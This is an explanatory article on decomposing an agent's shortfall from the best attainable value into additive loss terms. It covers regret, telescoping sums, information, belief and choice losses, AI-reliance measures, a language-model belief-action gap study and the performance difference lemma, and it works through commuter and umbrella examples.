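# Decomposing an agent's suboptimality into additive loss terms

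## The gap, the comparator and the loss terms

In decision theory and machine learning, an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a commuter, a chess program, a firm or a trained neural network. Most agents achieve less than they could have. Decomposing an agent's suboptimality means writing that shortfall as a sum of smaller losses, each attributed to a specific source, such as information the agent lacked, a bad choice at one step, or too little training data. The decomposition can help people decide what to improve. If 30 of the 35 points an agent loses come from missing information, getting that information seems better than retraining the agent, though this inference can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

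### One driver, three gaps

Blum and Mansour's *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* introduces repeated decisions with a driver who picks a route to work each morning. That example is enough to define the vocabulary. Suppose the driver leaves at eight and starts work at nine. The highway takes 20 minutes when it is clear and 50 when it is jammed, and the back road always takes 30. The highway jams on half of all mornings. It also rains on half of all mornings, and the highway jams on 80% of rainy mornings and 20% of dry ones.

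The *objective* is the function by which someone judges the agent's results. Here it is the number of minutes to spare at nine o'clock, which is 40 for a clear highway, 10 for a jammed one, and 30 for the back road. Higher is better. A *policy* is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each situation, possibly at random. Always taking the highway is a policy, as are taking the back road when it rains and tossing a coin. The *value* of a policy is the expected total of the objective when the agent follows it. Always taking the highway has a value of ½ × 40 + ½ × 10 = 25 minutes a day. Russell and Subramanian define an agent's value in much the same way in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, and they stress that the objective is external to the agent. Whoever sets the problem chooses the objective, and the agent need not contain any representation of it.

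A *comparator* is the policy or outcome that the analyst treats as the attainable best. The *suboptimality gap* is the comparator's value minus the agent's value. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, write it as

$$\text{SubOpt}(\pi) = V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi^*$ the optimal one. Now take a driver who always uses the highway, and try three comparators.

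| Comparator | What it does | Value | Driver's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-knowing | Takes the highway exactly when it is clear | 35 | 10 |
| Best policy given the weather | Highway when dry, back road in rain | 32 | 7 |
| Best policy that uses one road every day | Always the back road | 30 | 5 |

The middle row follows from the highway's value, which is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 minutes on a dry morning and only 16 on a wet one. The driver behaves identically in all three rows, so a gap means little unless the comparator is stated.

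Russell and Subramanian point out that the classical standard of rationality requires an agent to maximize expected utility given what it has observed, not to be omniscient. By that standard, the driver is not at fault for the 3 minutes between the first two rows. They then argue that even this standard is too demanding, because computing the best action takes time, and they propose comparing an agent with the best program that its own machine can run. In their toy example, three decision procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and deliver results of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and a deadline falls at random within ten seconds. An agent that needed no time to think would score 0.7, while the best program available scores 0.25. A program that runs only the slowest procedure finishes in time 30% of the time and scores 0.21, so it falls 0.49 short of the agent that needs no time and 0.04 short of the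 best program.

Readers also need to check what a paper means by words like "omniscient". In *Chained Information-Theoretic bounds and Tight Regret Rate for Linear Bandit Problems* (2024), the omniscient agent knows the true reward function and picks the action with the highest expected reward. In the commuter example, this agent would know the odds of a jam but not this morning's traffic. That knowledge is worth 30 minutes, or 32 if the agent can also look at the sky, but never 35.

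### Regret

*Regret* is a shortfall against a stated comparator, usually summed over rounds of play or learning. It differs from a gap mostly in how the shortfall is tallied. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a policy's regret as the expected return of the best policy in some class, chosen with knowledge of the true environment, minus the policy's own expected return.

For an agent that learns, *cumulative regret* is the sum of the per-round gaps. Suppose a newcomer to the town takes the highway on 12 of the first 50 mornings before settling on the back road for good. The highway takes 5 minutes longer on average, so the newcomer's regret against "always the back road" is 60 minutes. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the usual aim is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average per round shrinks to zero. The newcomer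 achieves this because regret stays at 60 minutes after the last highway morning. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) distinguishes cumulative regret from final suboptimality, which is the gap of the decision the learner ends up with. The newcomer's final gap against the same comparator is 0. Which measure is relevant depends on whether the time lost while learning matters.

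*External regret* compares the agent's play with the best fixed action in hindsight, using actual outcomes instead of expected values. In a week when the highway jams only on Wednesday, taking it every day would yield 40 + 40 + 10 + 40 + 40 = 170 minutes, and taking the back road every day would yield 150. A driver who took the back road all week has an external regret of 20, even though the back road had the higher expected value. A driver who took the back road on Wednesday and the highway on the other days gets 190 minutes and has an external regret of −20. Regret can be negative when the agent can switch actions, because the comparator is a single fixed action.

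A stricter measure, *dynamic regret*, lets the comparator change every round. Making the best choice each day gives a total of 190, so the back-road driver's dynamic regret is 40. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) defines both measures and notes that external regret never exceeds dynamic regret.

No learner can guarantee low regret under the stricter measure, which compares it with the best sequence of choices. Blum and Mansour prove this with a short construction, stated in losses (costs between 0 and 1, so lower is better). Each morning an adversary looks at the probabilities with which the driver will choose each of two roads, then gives the less likely road a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1. Over 100 mornings the driver's expected loss is at least 50, while the best sequence of choices has a loss of 0. The best single road is a weaker comparator, but a learner can guarantee much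 lower regret against it. Blum and Mansour describe a method that gradually shifts weight away from roads that have done badly. Its regret over $T$ rounds with $N$ actions is at most $2\sqrt{T \ln N}$, which is about 17 here. Over 10,000 mornings, regret against the best sequence is at least 5,000, while the bound on regret against the best single road is about 167.

All hindsight comparisons of this kind assume that the past would have looked the same had the agent acted differently. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) observes that regret has a simple meaning when the environment does not react to the agent's earlier actions. If other drivers respond to where this driver goes, the record of highway traffic does not show what traffic would have been like had this driver taken the highway.

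### Telescoping

Nearly every decomposition of a gap rests on one piece of algebra. Take any list of values that begins with the comparator's, $V_0$, and ends with the agent's, $V_n$. Then

$$V_0 - V_n = (V_0 - V_1) + (V_1 - V_2) + \dots + (V_{n-1} - V_n),$$

because each intermediate value appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and cancels. This is *telescoping*, and each bracket is a *loss term*. The commuter's three comparators already form such a list: 35, 32, 30 and the achieved 25 give 10 = 3 + 2 + 5. Three minutes go with not knowing about the jam, two with a rule that ignores the weather, and five with picking the worse of the two roads.

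The same construction works for a trained system. Suppose the best attainable score on some task is 100. The best policy in the agent's class, the set of policies its design can represent, scores 90. A perfect optimizer run on the available data would produce a policy in that class that scores 80. The agent scores 65.

| Step down the ladder | Values | Loss term |
|---|---|---|
| From the attainable best to the best in the agent's class | 100 → 90 | 10 |
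| From the best in class to the result of ideal training | 90 → 80 | 10 |
| From ideal training to what the agent achieved | 80 → 65 | 15 |
| Whole gap | 100 → 65 | 35 |

So 35 = 10 + 10 + 15, and the largest single term lies between ideal training and the training that took place.

The algebra holds for any choice of rungs, including unhelpful ones. If a middle rung is the score of an agent that acts at random, say 20, the gap becomes 80 − 45 = 35, and this decomposition is exact but useless. Most of the skill in this field goes into finding good rungs, which are ones that somebody could build, or at least estimate, and that differ from their neighbours in only one respect.

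### Exact sums, signs and causes

An *exact decomposition* is a sum that equals the gap, while an upper bound is a sum that the gap cannot exceed. The two look similar and often appear a line apart in the same proof. *Scale-Free Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (2021), for example, compares a learner with the policy of always choosing one option (a "bandit" problem is a repeated choice among options whose payoffs the learner must discover). The mathematics breaks down when any option has probability zero, so the proof adds and subtracts a near-copy of the comparator that gives each of the other options a probability of one in $T$, which keeps the sum exact. The next line replaces the term for swapping comparators with a limit on how large it could be, which makes the sum an upper bound.

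Splitting regret by period can also produce an upper bound. Suppose the highway is always clear one week and always jammed the next, and a driver takes the back road throughout. Over the two weeks, the back road takes 250 minutes and the highway 300, so the back road is the best fixed choice and the driver's external regret is 0. Calculated separately, regret is 50 minutes in the first week and 0 in the second, for a total of 50. *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) proves the general inequality: regret over the whole period is at most the sum of the regrets over its parts, since the best comparator may differ from part to part. Even if one term in an upper bound is ten times another, its source may account for less of the loss, because the inequality behind the larger term may be loose.

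A loss term is guaranteed to be nonnegative when its upper rung is the best over some set of policies and its lower rung belongs to that set. The first two steps of the ladder above meet this condition. The third can be negative because real training can beat ideal training by luck. For example, an optimizer that stops early may fit the quirks of the data less closely. If the agent had scored 84, the sum would be 16 = 10 + 10 − 4. By contrast, *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (2022) derives an exact sum with no negative terms, in which expected regret is the total, over all options, of each option's gap multiplied by the expected number of times the learner picks it. The newcomer's 12 × 5 + 38 × 0 = 60 has this form.

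Jin and colleagues give an exact decomposition with signed terms, for agents that learn from a fixed dataset and cannot gather more. Suppose a driver consults a log with a single highway trip, made on a clear morning, and many trips by the back road. The log suggests 40 minutes to spare for the highway and 30 for the back road, so the driver takes the highway, and the true gap is 30 − 25 = 5. Their three terms are as follows:

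- The overestimate of the chosen road, 40 − 25 = 15, which they call spurious correlation.
- The underestimate of the best road, 30 − 30 = 0, which they call intrinsic uncertainty.
- The estimated value of the best road minus that of the chosen one, 30 − 40 = −10, which they call optimization error.

The terms sum to the true gap: 15 + 0 − 10 = 5. Percentage shares generally stop making sense once a term can be negative; here, spurious correlation would account for 300% of the gap. Jin and colleagues then drop the last term, which is never positive for an agent that picks whatever looks best on its estimates. This leaves a valid upper bound of 15, three times the true gap.

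They head this part of their paper "What Causes Suboptimality?", but a telescoped sum is an accounting identity that holds whatever produced the numbers. A causal claim is about what would happen if one thing changed, and it needs further assumptions. Frank (2026) makes this point in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* about a large family of decompositions in biology, economics and demography. Each splits a change into the part that comes from one factor, with the other held constant, and a remainder. Frank calls the split purely descriptive and adds that it can be read causally only with an assumption about what stays constant while something else varies.

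The commuter example shows how much the two readings can differ. In 10 = 3 + 2 + 5, the term for ignoring the weather is 2 minutes. But if the driver who always takes the highway starts using the back road on wet mornings, the value rises from 25 to 32, a gain of 7. The identity is correct, but it would be wrong to predict from it that this driver would gain 2 minutes by responding to the weather, because the 2 measures what weather information adds for someone who already uses the better fixed road. Terms can therefore depend on the order of the rungs. The choice of baseline can also reverse a conclusion. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) showed this for a standard method of explaining differences between two groups.

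Analysts build ladders along several different lines, and the same gap can often go through more than one of them.

| Split by | What the loss terms stand for | For the commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Missing information, wrong beliefs, poor choices | Not knowing about the jam, or misjudging how often jams occur |
| Place | Time steps, options or decision points | Monday's loss, Tuesday's loss, and so on |
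| Learning error | Limited models, limited data, incomplete optimization | Considering only one-road rules, or logging a single highway trip |
| Objective | Pursuit of a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended objective | Minimizing distance when time is what counts |
| Randomness | Systematic error (bias) and spread around the average (variance) | Leaning towards the highway, or switching roads erratically |
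| Agent | Individual members and their failure to cooperate; the total is welfare regret, the best achievable average payoff of a group minus the actual one | Every driver crowding onto the same road |

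## Loss from missing information, wrong beliefs and poor choices

Someone caught in the rain without an umbrella may have had no way of knowing it would rain. They may also have misjudged the odds, or judged them correctly and left the umbrella at home anyway. Splitting a loss by cause means measuring how much each of these contributed to the loss from a single decision.

### One decision, three losses

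Suppose the probability of rain is 0.4 given all the available evidence. Taking an umbrella has a utility of 8 if it rains and 6 if it stays dry. Going without one has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry.

| | Rain (0.4) | Dry (0.6) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the weather | 8 | 10 | 9.2 |
| Always take the umbrella | 8 | 6 | 6.8 |
| Never take it | 0 | 10 | 6.0 |

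Now take an agent that believes the probability of rain is 0.2. On that belief the umbrella looks worth 6.4 and going without looks worth 8, so the agent goes without. Its actual value is 6, which is 3.2 short of perfect knowledge. Two rungs between those values split the gap:

- *Information loss* is the value of perfect knowledge minus the value of the best action given the evidence, 9.2 − 6.8 = 2.4.
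- *Belief loss* is the value of that best action minus the value of the action the agent's belief recommends, 6.8 − 6 = 0.8.
- *Choice loss* is the value of the recommended action minus the value of the action the agent takes, 6 − 6 = 0.

In symbols, let $p$ be the correct probabilities, $q$ the agent's belief and $u(a)$ the payoff of action $a$ in whatever weather occurs. Let $a_p$ and $a_q$ be the best actions according to $p$ and $q$, and $a$ the action taken. The gap is then

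$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_p\big[\max_{a'} u(a')\big]-\mathbb{E}_p[u(a_p)]}_{\text{information loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_p[u(a_p)]-\mathbb{E}_p[u(a_q)]}_{\text{belief loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_p[u(a_q)]-\mathbb{E}_p[u(a)]}_{\text{choice loss}}.$$

Every expectation uses the correct probabilities. The agent's belief determines which action $a_q$ is, but not how much that action is worth. Otherwise the middle terms would not cancel, because going without the umbrella would be worth 8 in one term and 6 in another.

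Choice loss can be negative, but information loss and belief loss cannot, because $a_p$ is by definition the best action under $p$. Suppose the same agent, still believing that rain has probability 0.2, picks up the umbrella by mistake. It gets 6.8, so its choice loss is 6 − 6.8 = −0.8 and its total loss is 2.4 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 2.4, the same as for an agent with correct beliefs and no choice errors. The two agents still need different treatment, because training the first agent to act reliably on its beliefs without correcting them would lower its value from 6.8 to 6.

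The border between information loss and belief loss depends on what the analyst counts as evidence. If an agent never looks at the barometer in the hall, the resulting loss is belief loss if the analyst counts the barometer as available evidence, and information loss otherwise. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) measures this kind of neglect by calculating how much a rational agent could improve on people's decisions if it also used the signals those people had in front of them.

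### The value of information

If the payoffs are in money, the information loss of 2.4 is also the most the agent should pay for a perfect forecast. Decision theorists call this quantity the expected value of perfect information. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) is the classic treatment of the idea.

The same method measures the value of an imperfect forecast. Suppose a forecast is right on 80% of wet days and 80% of dry ones. A forecast of rain raises the probability of rain to 0.73, and a dry forecast lowers it to 0.14. An agent that takes the umbrella when the forecast is rain and leaves it when the forecast is dry earns 8.08 on average, so the forecast is worth 8.08 − 6.8 = 1.28. The remaining 9.2 − 8.08 = 1.12 is the loss from the uncertainty that the forecast leaves.

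*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a signal as the largest reduction in expected loss that someone could achieve by using it. This value is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore the signal, but it can be zero even when the signal is informative. For example, the agent should take the umbrella whenever the probability of rain exceeds one third. A forecast that is right only 55% of the time leaves that probability at 0.35 even when it predicts a dry day, so the agent should take the umbrella regardless and the forecast has no value.

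The values of separate signals also don't add up. Amin and colleagues describe a rare disease that doctors treat only above some threshold of confidence. The doctor's observations alone may never justify that much confidence, and neither may an AI system's reading of the records, but the two together might. Each signal then has value only in combination with the other. By contrast, when the AI system mostly repeats what the doctor already knows, its advice adds little, however accurate it is. In an experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), people improved more on their unaided performance when the AI model had more information that complemented their own, which fits this account.

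Information can make a person worse off if they misuse it. Amin and colleagues write the benefit of AI advice as the value it adds beyond what the person knows, minus a penalty for using it badly. They study correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they rest on the same evidence. In the umbrella example, suppose the agent hears the 55% forecast, then hears a friend repeat it, and counts it twice. After a dry forecast, the agent now puts the probability of rain at 0.31 instead of 0.35. Because 0.31 is below one third, it leaves the umbrella at home. The friend's report adds no information, but double-counting it lowers the agent's average value by 0.12, from 6.8 to 6.68.

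In the model that Amin and colleagues analyze, the effect of an AI system's advice depends on how much the system's information overlaps with the person's. With little overlap, advice helps even people who double-count the shared information. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI system makes their decisions worse, while advice from a strong one improves them. With heavy overlap, the best arrangement is always either the person alone or the AI system alone. These theorems assume that people never learn to correct for double-counting, so they are a poor guide to people who do.

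### Errors that cost value and errors that do not

Because of the one-third threshold, a larger error in belief can produce a smaller belief loss. An agent that puts the probability of rain at 0.9 is off by 0.5 but loses nothing, since it still takes the umbrella, while an agent that puts it at 0.3 is off by only 0.1 but leaves the umbrella behind and loses 0.8.

The same thing happens to agents that plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts the result of each action. Developers often judge world models by their average prediction error. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested that practice in an 8×8 grid where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe each situation. Six matter for the decision, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and the rest are irrelevant, such as a colour with no effect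 and the position of an object that wanders at random.

Wang and colleagues built 48 models by adding controlled amounts of noise to the true dynamics, and gave them all the same planner. Two had almost identical total errors, 0.151 and 0.152. The model with its noise on the irrelevant numbers reached the goal 97% of the time, as often as a model with no noise, while the model with most of its noise on the relevant numbers reached it 37% of the time. Across these 48 models and seven neural networks trained on data, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the relevant numbers.

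Small errors on relevant numbers often did no harm. The planner rounds positions to whole cells, so success held steady while the noise was small and collapsed once the noise often pushed predictions into the wrong cell. Which numbers were relevant also depended on the task. In a second task, the colour determined which of two goals gave a reward and which was a hazard. Noise on the colour, which had been harmless before, now cut success to 82%. A model with the same noise on a different number stayed at 97%, although its total error was slightly higher.

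Part of this result follows from the design. The planner looks up the exact value of each predicted situation using only the relevant numbers, so errors in the other six could not have affected it. The experiment shows how badly total error can mislead, but errors in irrelevant details could harm a planner that uses them. The evidence from trained networks is even weaker. Neither measure ranked the seven networks reliably, and one trained only on the relevant numbers had the lowest relevant error but reached the goal only 4% of the time. Another learned from random movements, which seldom included picking up the key. It failed to predict that the agent would be carrying the key afterwards, and its success rate was 0%, even though its total error matched that of noisy models that succeeded 97% of the time. Averaging can hide an error on a rare but decisive event, as well as an error on a decisive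 number. Belief loss avoids both problems because it measures error by the value of the resulting action, but calculating it requires knowing what the actions are worth.

### Information that arrives and gets lost

The agent may also receive evidence but fail to keep it in a usable form. Suppose it hears the 80% forecast each morning but remembers only that there was a forecast. Its best choice with that memory is to take the umbrella every day, for a value of 6.8 rather than 8.08. If it instead leaves the umbrella at home every day, it gets 6.

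| Step down the ladder | Values | Loss term |
|---|---|---|
| From perfect knowledge to the best use of the forecast | 9.2 → 8.08 | 1.12 |
| From there to the best use of what the agent remembers | 8.08 → 6.8 | 1.28 |
| From there to what the agent does | 6.8 → 6 | 0.8 |

The middle term is *representation loss*, which no change in behaviour can remove while the agent's memory stays the same. The last term is *execution loss*, which comes from using that memory poorly. A larger network or a better memory might reduce representation loss, and more training on the same task might reduce execution loss.

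Bennett (2026), in *Regret Is Weighted Forgetting*, proves an exact version of this split for agents that answer yes-or-no bets. The agent's memory sorts histories into cells. The agent cannot tell apart two histories in the same cell, so for any given bet it must say yes with the same probability in both. Bennett measures regret as the fraction of the best attainable chance of winning that the agent gives up. If the right answer wins 90% of the time and the wrong one 10%, answering wrongly gives up 89% of that chance. If the odds are 55 to 45, it gives up only 18%. Each situation's weight is its frequency times the fraction given up by answering wrongly.

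In an example with two cells, the first contains situations where "yes" is correct, with a total weight of 0.30, and situations where "no" is correct, with a total weight of 0.20. Always saying yes there loses 0.20, and always saying no loses 0.30. Mixing the two answers loses an amount in between, so the agent loses at least 0.20. The second cell contains only situations where "no" is correct, so always saying no there loses nothing. The representation loss is therefore 0.20. If the agent says yes 80% of the time in the first cell and always says no in the second, its regret is 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.22, and the extra 0.02 is execution loss. Choosing the best answer in each cell would recover only that 0.02, and recovering the rest would require a better memory.

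The proof also shows that merging two histories adds no representation loss if the same answer is best for both on every relevant bet, so a memory can discard a great deal without such loss. Dividing a cell more finely never increases the loss. These results hold for a fixed memory and a fixed set of bets. In a neural network that learns its memory and behaviour together, the two loss terms depend on where the analyst chooses to separate memory from behaviour.

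*TTSE* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar split to language-model agents that write notes from experience. The agent keeps facts about its environment (for example, "objects in closed containers are invisible until opened") separate from conditional advice about how to act. For a given set of facts, representation regret is the gap between an all-knowing agent and the best available policy that uses those facts, and execution regret is the gap between that policy and the agent's actual one. Both terms are nonnegative, and they add up exactly to the total gap between the all-knowing agent and the actual policy.

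Bennett's best agent, however, knows only the complete history, while the comparator in *TTSE* also sees hidden conditions that the history may not reveal. The two representation terms therefore measure different things. For the forgetful umbrella agent, the representation loss is 1.28 with Bennett's comparator and 9.2 − 6.8 = 2.4 with the *TTSE* comparator. The additional 1.12 comes from uncertainty that no memory of the forecast could remove, so the larger figure overstates the benefit of better notes.

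Pei and colleagues also bound the representation term by the probability of misidentifying the hidden condition times the largest loss from acting on the wrong one. They assume that the agent's policies include the right action for each condition it identifies. If the agent misidentifies the condition 10% of the time and the largest loss is 0.5, the term is at most 0.05.

Pei and colleagues tested the system on a benchmark of business tasks. The agent scored 0.095 with no notes, 0.192 with facts alone, 0.238 with advice alone and 0.262 with both. They say these results are consistent with the decomposition but do not verify its terms. That caution is right, because the separate gains of 0.097 and 0.143 sum to 0.240, while both kinds of notes together gained only 0.167. Facts probably help an agent to act, and advice probably contains some facts, so removing one kind of note may not isolate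 a single loss term.

### People reading charts and taking advice

An experimenter can see what a person chose but usually not what they believed. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) works around this problem by comparing people with a hypothetical rational agent facing the same task. In its main example, a person decides whether to salt a car park before a cold night. They lose 100 points if they don't salt and it freezes, and 10 points if they salt and it doesn't. The forecast is always centred on 5°C, but its spread varies, so the probability of freezing is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, each equally often.

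A rational agent that never sees the forecast never salts, and scores −7.96 on average. One that reads the spread correctly salts on the two riskier forecasts and scores −5.69, so the information is worth 2.27 points. A chart that shows only the average temperature provides none of this value, however well people read it. Researchers can also use this calculation to spot a weak experiment before running it. If participants earn a dollar per decision plus a cent per point, reading the chart perfectly raises their expected pay from 92.0 to 94.3 cents per decision, which gives them little reason to study it.

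To separate misreading the forecasts from choosing badly, Wu and colleagues ask how well a rational agent could do if it saw only the person's choices. Suppose a person salts the car park on the two safe forecasts and leaves it unsalted on the two risky ones, scoring about −11.5. Anyone who saw these choices could reverse them and score −5.69, so the person must have told the safe forecasts from the risky ones. Wu and colleagues therefore count the whole loss of 5.8 as optimization loss. Their belief loss covers only a failure to distinguish between situations. A belief that is consistently too high or too low, which counts as belief loss in the umbrella example, falls under optimization loss here.

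The method can fail when people have few options. A reader who never salts scores −7.96, and the calculation counts the entire 2.27 as belief loss. But that reader may have understood all four forecasts perfectly and wrongly thought that salting is worthwhile only above 20%. Wu and colleagues recommend offering finer choices or asking people for probabilities, because a yes-or-no decision reveals little about belief.

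Members of the same group then applied the approach to people who receive AI recommendations. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate reliance loss, which comes from following the AI system too often or too rarely, from discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. Suppose a person and an AI system disagree on ten cases, the AI system is right on six, and a perfect judge could tell which six and so get all ten right. The person follows the AI system on five of the six cases where it is right and three of the four where it is wrong, and so gets six right. Anyone who follows it eight times can get at most eight right, so the reliance loss is two cases (ten minus eight) and the discrimination loss is two (eight minus six).

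The distinction changed the interpretation of an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Explanations of the AI system's answers had not improved results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the system too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed it more often than was ideal, but found that this accounted for very little of the loss, most of which came from following it on the wrong questions. This suggests that explanations that help people recognize when the system is likely to fail would be more useful than attempts to lower their trust in general. The analysis used a generous benchmark, which assumed a rational agent could have foreseen the outcomes in the data, but a more conservative estimate supported the same conclusions.

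*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed two other studies and also found that most of the possible gain would come from people making better use of the case itself. If explanations helped people extract the information in the texts they were judging, accuracy could rise above what the AI prediction alone allows by roughly 10% in one study and 15% in the other.

### The belief-action gap in a language model

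Researchers can try to read a language model's beliefs from the network itself. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model moved through a 9×9 grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step it received the whole grid as text, wrote out its reasoning and chose one of four directions. The researchers recorded 200 trajectories with 3,194 decisions. For comparison, they made the model choose directly from the prompt, before any reasoning.

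They estimated beliefs with *probes*, which are small classifiers that they trained to predict the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open from the network's internal activity. Together the probes give a probability for each of the 142 possible states. The researchers then inferred how much the model valued each state from the moves it chose. Let $\hat q$ be the estimated belief and $g(a)$ the inferred value of the state that action $a$ leads to. The total splits exactly into two terms:

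$$\Delta = \underbrace{\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{\hat q}[g(a')]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat q}[g(a)]}_{\text{belief-action gap } R}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat q}\big[\max_{a'} g(a')\big]-\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{\hat q}[g(a')]}_{\text{value of perfect information } I}.$$

The belief-action gap resembles choice loss, and $I$ resembles information loss. The calculation has no counterpart to belief loss because it treats the estimated belief as correct.

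| Decisions | Stage | Total $\Delta$ | Belief-action gap $R$ | Perfect information $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,194 | Before reasoning | 0.681 | 0.467 | 0.214 |
| | After reasoning | 0.582 | 0.268 | 0.314 |
| 2,465 with every probe correct | Before reasoning | 0.676 | 0.514 | 0.163 |
| | After reasoning | 0.554 | 0.288 | 0.266 |
| 762 in states new to the probes | Before reasoning | 0.700 | 0.316 | 0.384 |
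| | After reasoning | 0.670 | 0.199 | 0.472 |

Reasoning reduced the total loss only modestly because two larger changes partly offset each other. The gap between the model's estimated beliefs and its actions shrank in all three groups of decisions, but those beliefs became more spread out.

The total measures consistency, not performance in the grid. The two can rank agents differently, as the umbrella example shows. At the agent's own belief of 0.2, perfect knowledge is worth 9.6, going without the umbrella is worth 8 and taking it is worth 6.4. The agent that goes without has a total of 1.6, all of it value of perfect information. The agent that takes the umbrella by mistake has a total of 3.2, half of it belief-action gap. Although its total is higher, the second agent does better at the true probabilities, with a loss of 2.4 compared with 3.2 for the first.

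The prompt showed the entire grid and every move had a predictable result, so information loss in the earlier sense was zero. The information term of 0.314 must come from imperfect internal beliefs, from the probes' failure to read them, or from both. In new states, the probes identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it, compared with 2.6% for guessing. In a test on 15 states, the model was right every time when asked directly which neighbouring cells were walls, while the probes' accuracy ranged from 73% to 100% depending on the direction. Some of the apparent uncertainty may therefore come from the probes. However, when asked directly, the model may work out an answer that it never used when choosing its move.

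The inferred values are also rough. They predicted 29.2% of the model's moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while random guessing among the four directions would predict 25%. The researchers fitted the two sets of values separately, so a unit before reasoning may not equal a unit after it. However, a change of scale alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the belief-action gap's share of the total, which does not depend on the unit, fell from 69% to 46%.

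Other evidence suggests that the model sometimes had the relevant information and failed to act on it. In three cases it walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked, that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points to see which move it preferred. Its preference changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes coincided with one of its six reports about the current state becoming correct or incorrect. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six reports stayed correct.

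What the model had written strongly influenced its choice. Adding one sentence in favour of its second-ranked move switched its preference in every case where it had been less than 70% confident in the move it eventually made, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% confident. A neutral sentence changed the preference 9.6% of the time. Editing the model's internal activity was much less effective. The researchers chose a site from which they could predict how settled the model's choice was, and pushed the activity there towards a particular move. This produced the intended move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push of the same size. They conclude that information can be readable inside a network without controlling what the network does, at least through the edits they tried. A large belief-action gap therefore suggests that the model uses its information poorly,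 but does not show which part of the model to change.

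## Loss by time step, option and decision point

When an agent makes several decisions in a row, each one affects the situations it meets later. The loss attributed to an early decision therefore depends on what the analyst assumes about the later ones. Under either of the two standard assumptions, the losses for each step add up exactly to the total, but the loss for a given step can differ greatly between them.

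### Markov decision processes and advantage

The usual model of a sequence of decisions is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The objective is the total reward over a horizon of $H$ steps.

In a two-step example, the agent first goes left or right, which gives no reward. Left leads to state X, where the good action gives a reward of 10 and the bad one 9. Right leads to state Y, where the good action gives 6 and the bad one 0. The optimal policy goes left and picks the good action, for a value of 10. The agent goes right, and it would pick the bad action in either state. Its value is 0, which is 10 below the optimal value.

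Three quantities describe a policy $\pi$ from the middle of the process. $V^\pi_h(s)$ is the expected reward from step $h$ onwards if the agent is in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. $Q^\pi_h(s,a)$ is the same, except that the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The *advantage* is the difference between them,

$$A^\pi_h(s,a)=Q^\pi_h(s,a)-V^\pi_h(s),$$

which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Under the agent's own policy, going left has an advantage of 9 − 0 = 9, because the agent would reach X and pick the action that pays 9. Under the optimal policy, going right has an advantage of 6 − 10 = −4, because an optimal player who found itself at Y would still collect 6.

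### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that these advantages add up to the difference in value between any two policies. They work with an endless process in which later rewards count for less. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, gives the version for a fixed number of steps:

$$V^{\pi'}-V^{\pi}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

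The states and actions come from following $\pi'$, while the advantages are those of $\pi$.

The proof is a telescoping sum. Follow $\pi'$ and write down $V^\pi_h(s_h)$ at every state on the way. Nothing remains to be earned after the last step, so $V^\pi_{H+1}=0$, and the successive changes in $V^\pi$ add up to $-V^\pi_1(s_1)$. Adding the rewards collected along the way and taking the average gives

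$$V^{\pi'}-V^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(r_h+V^\pi_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-V^\pi_h(s_h)\big)\Big].$$

For a given state and action, $r_h+V^\pi_{h+1}(s_{h+1})$ averages to $Q^\pi_h(s_h,a_h)$, so each bracket averages to an advantage.

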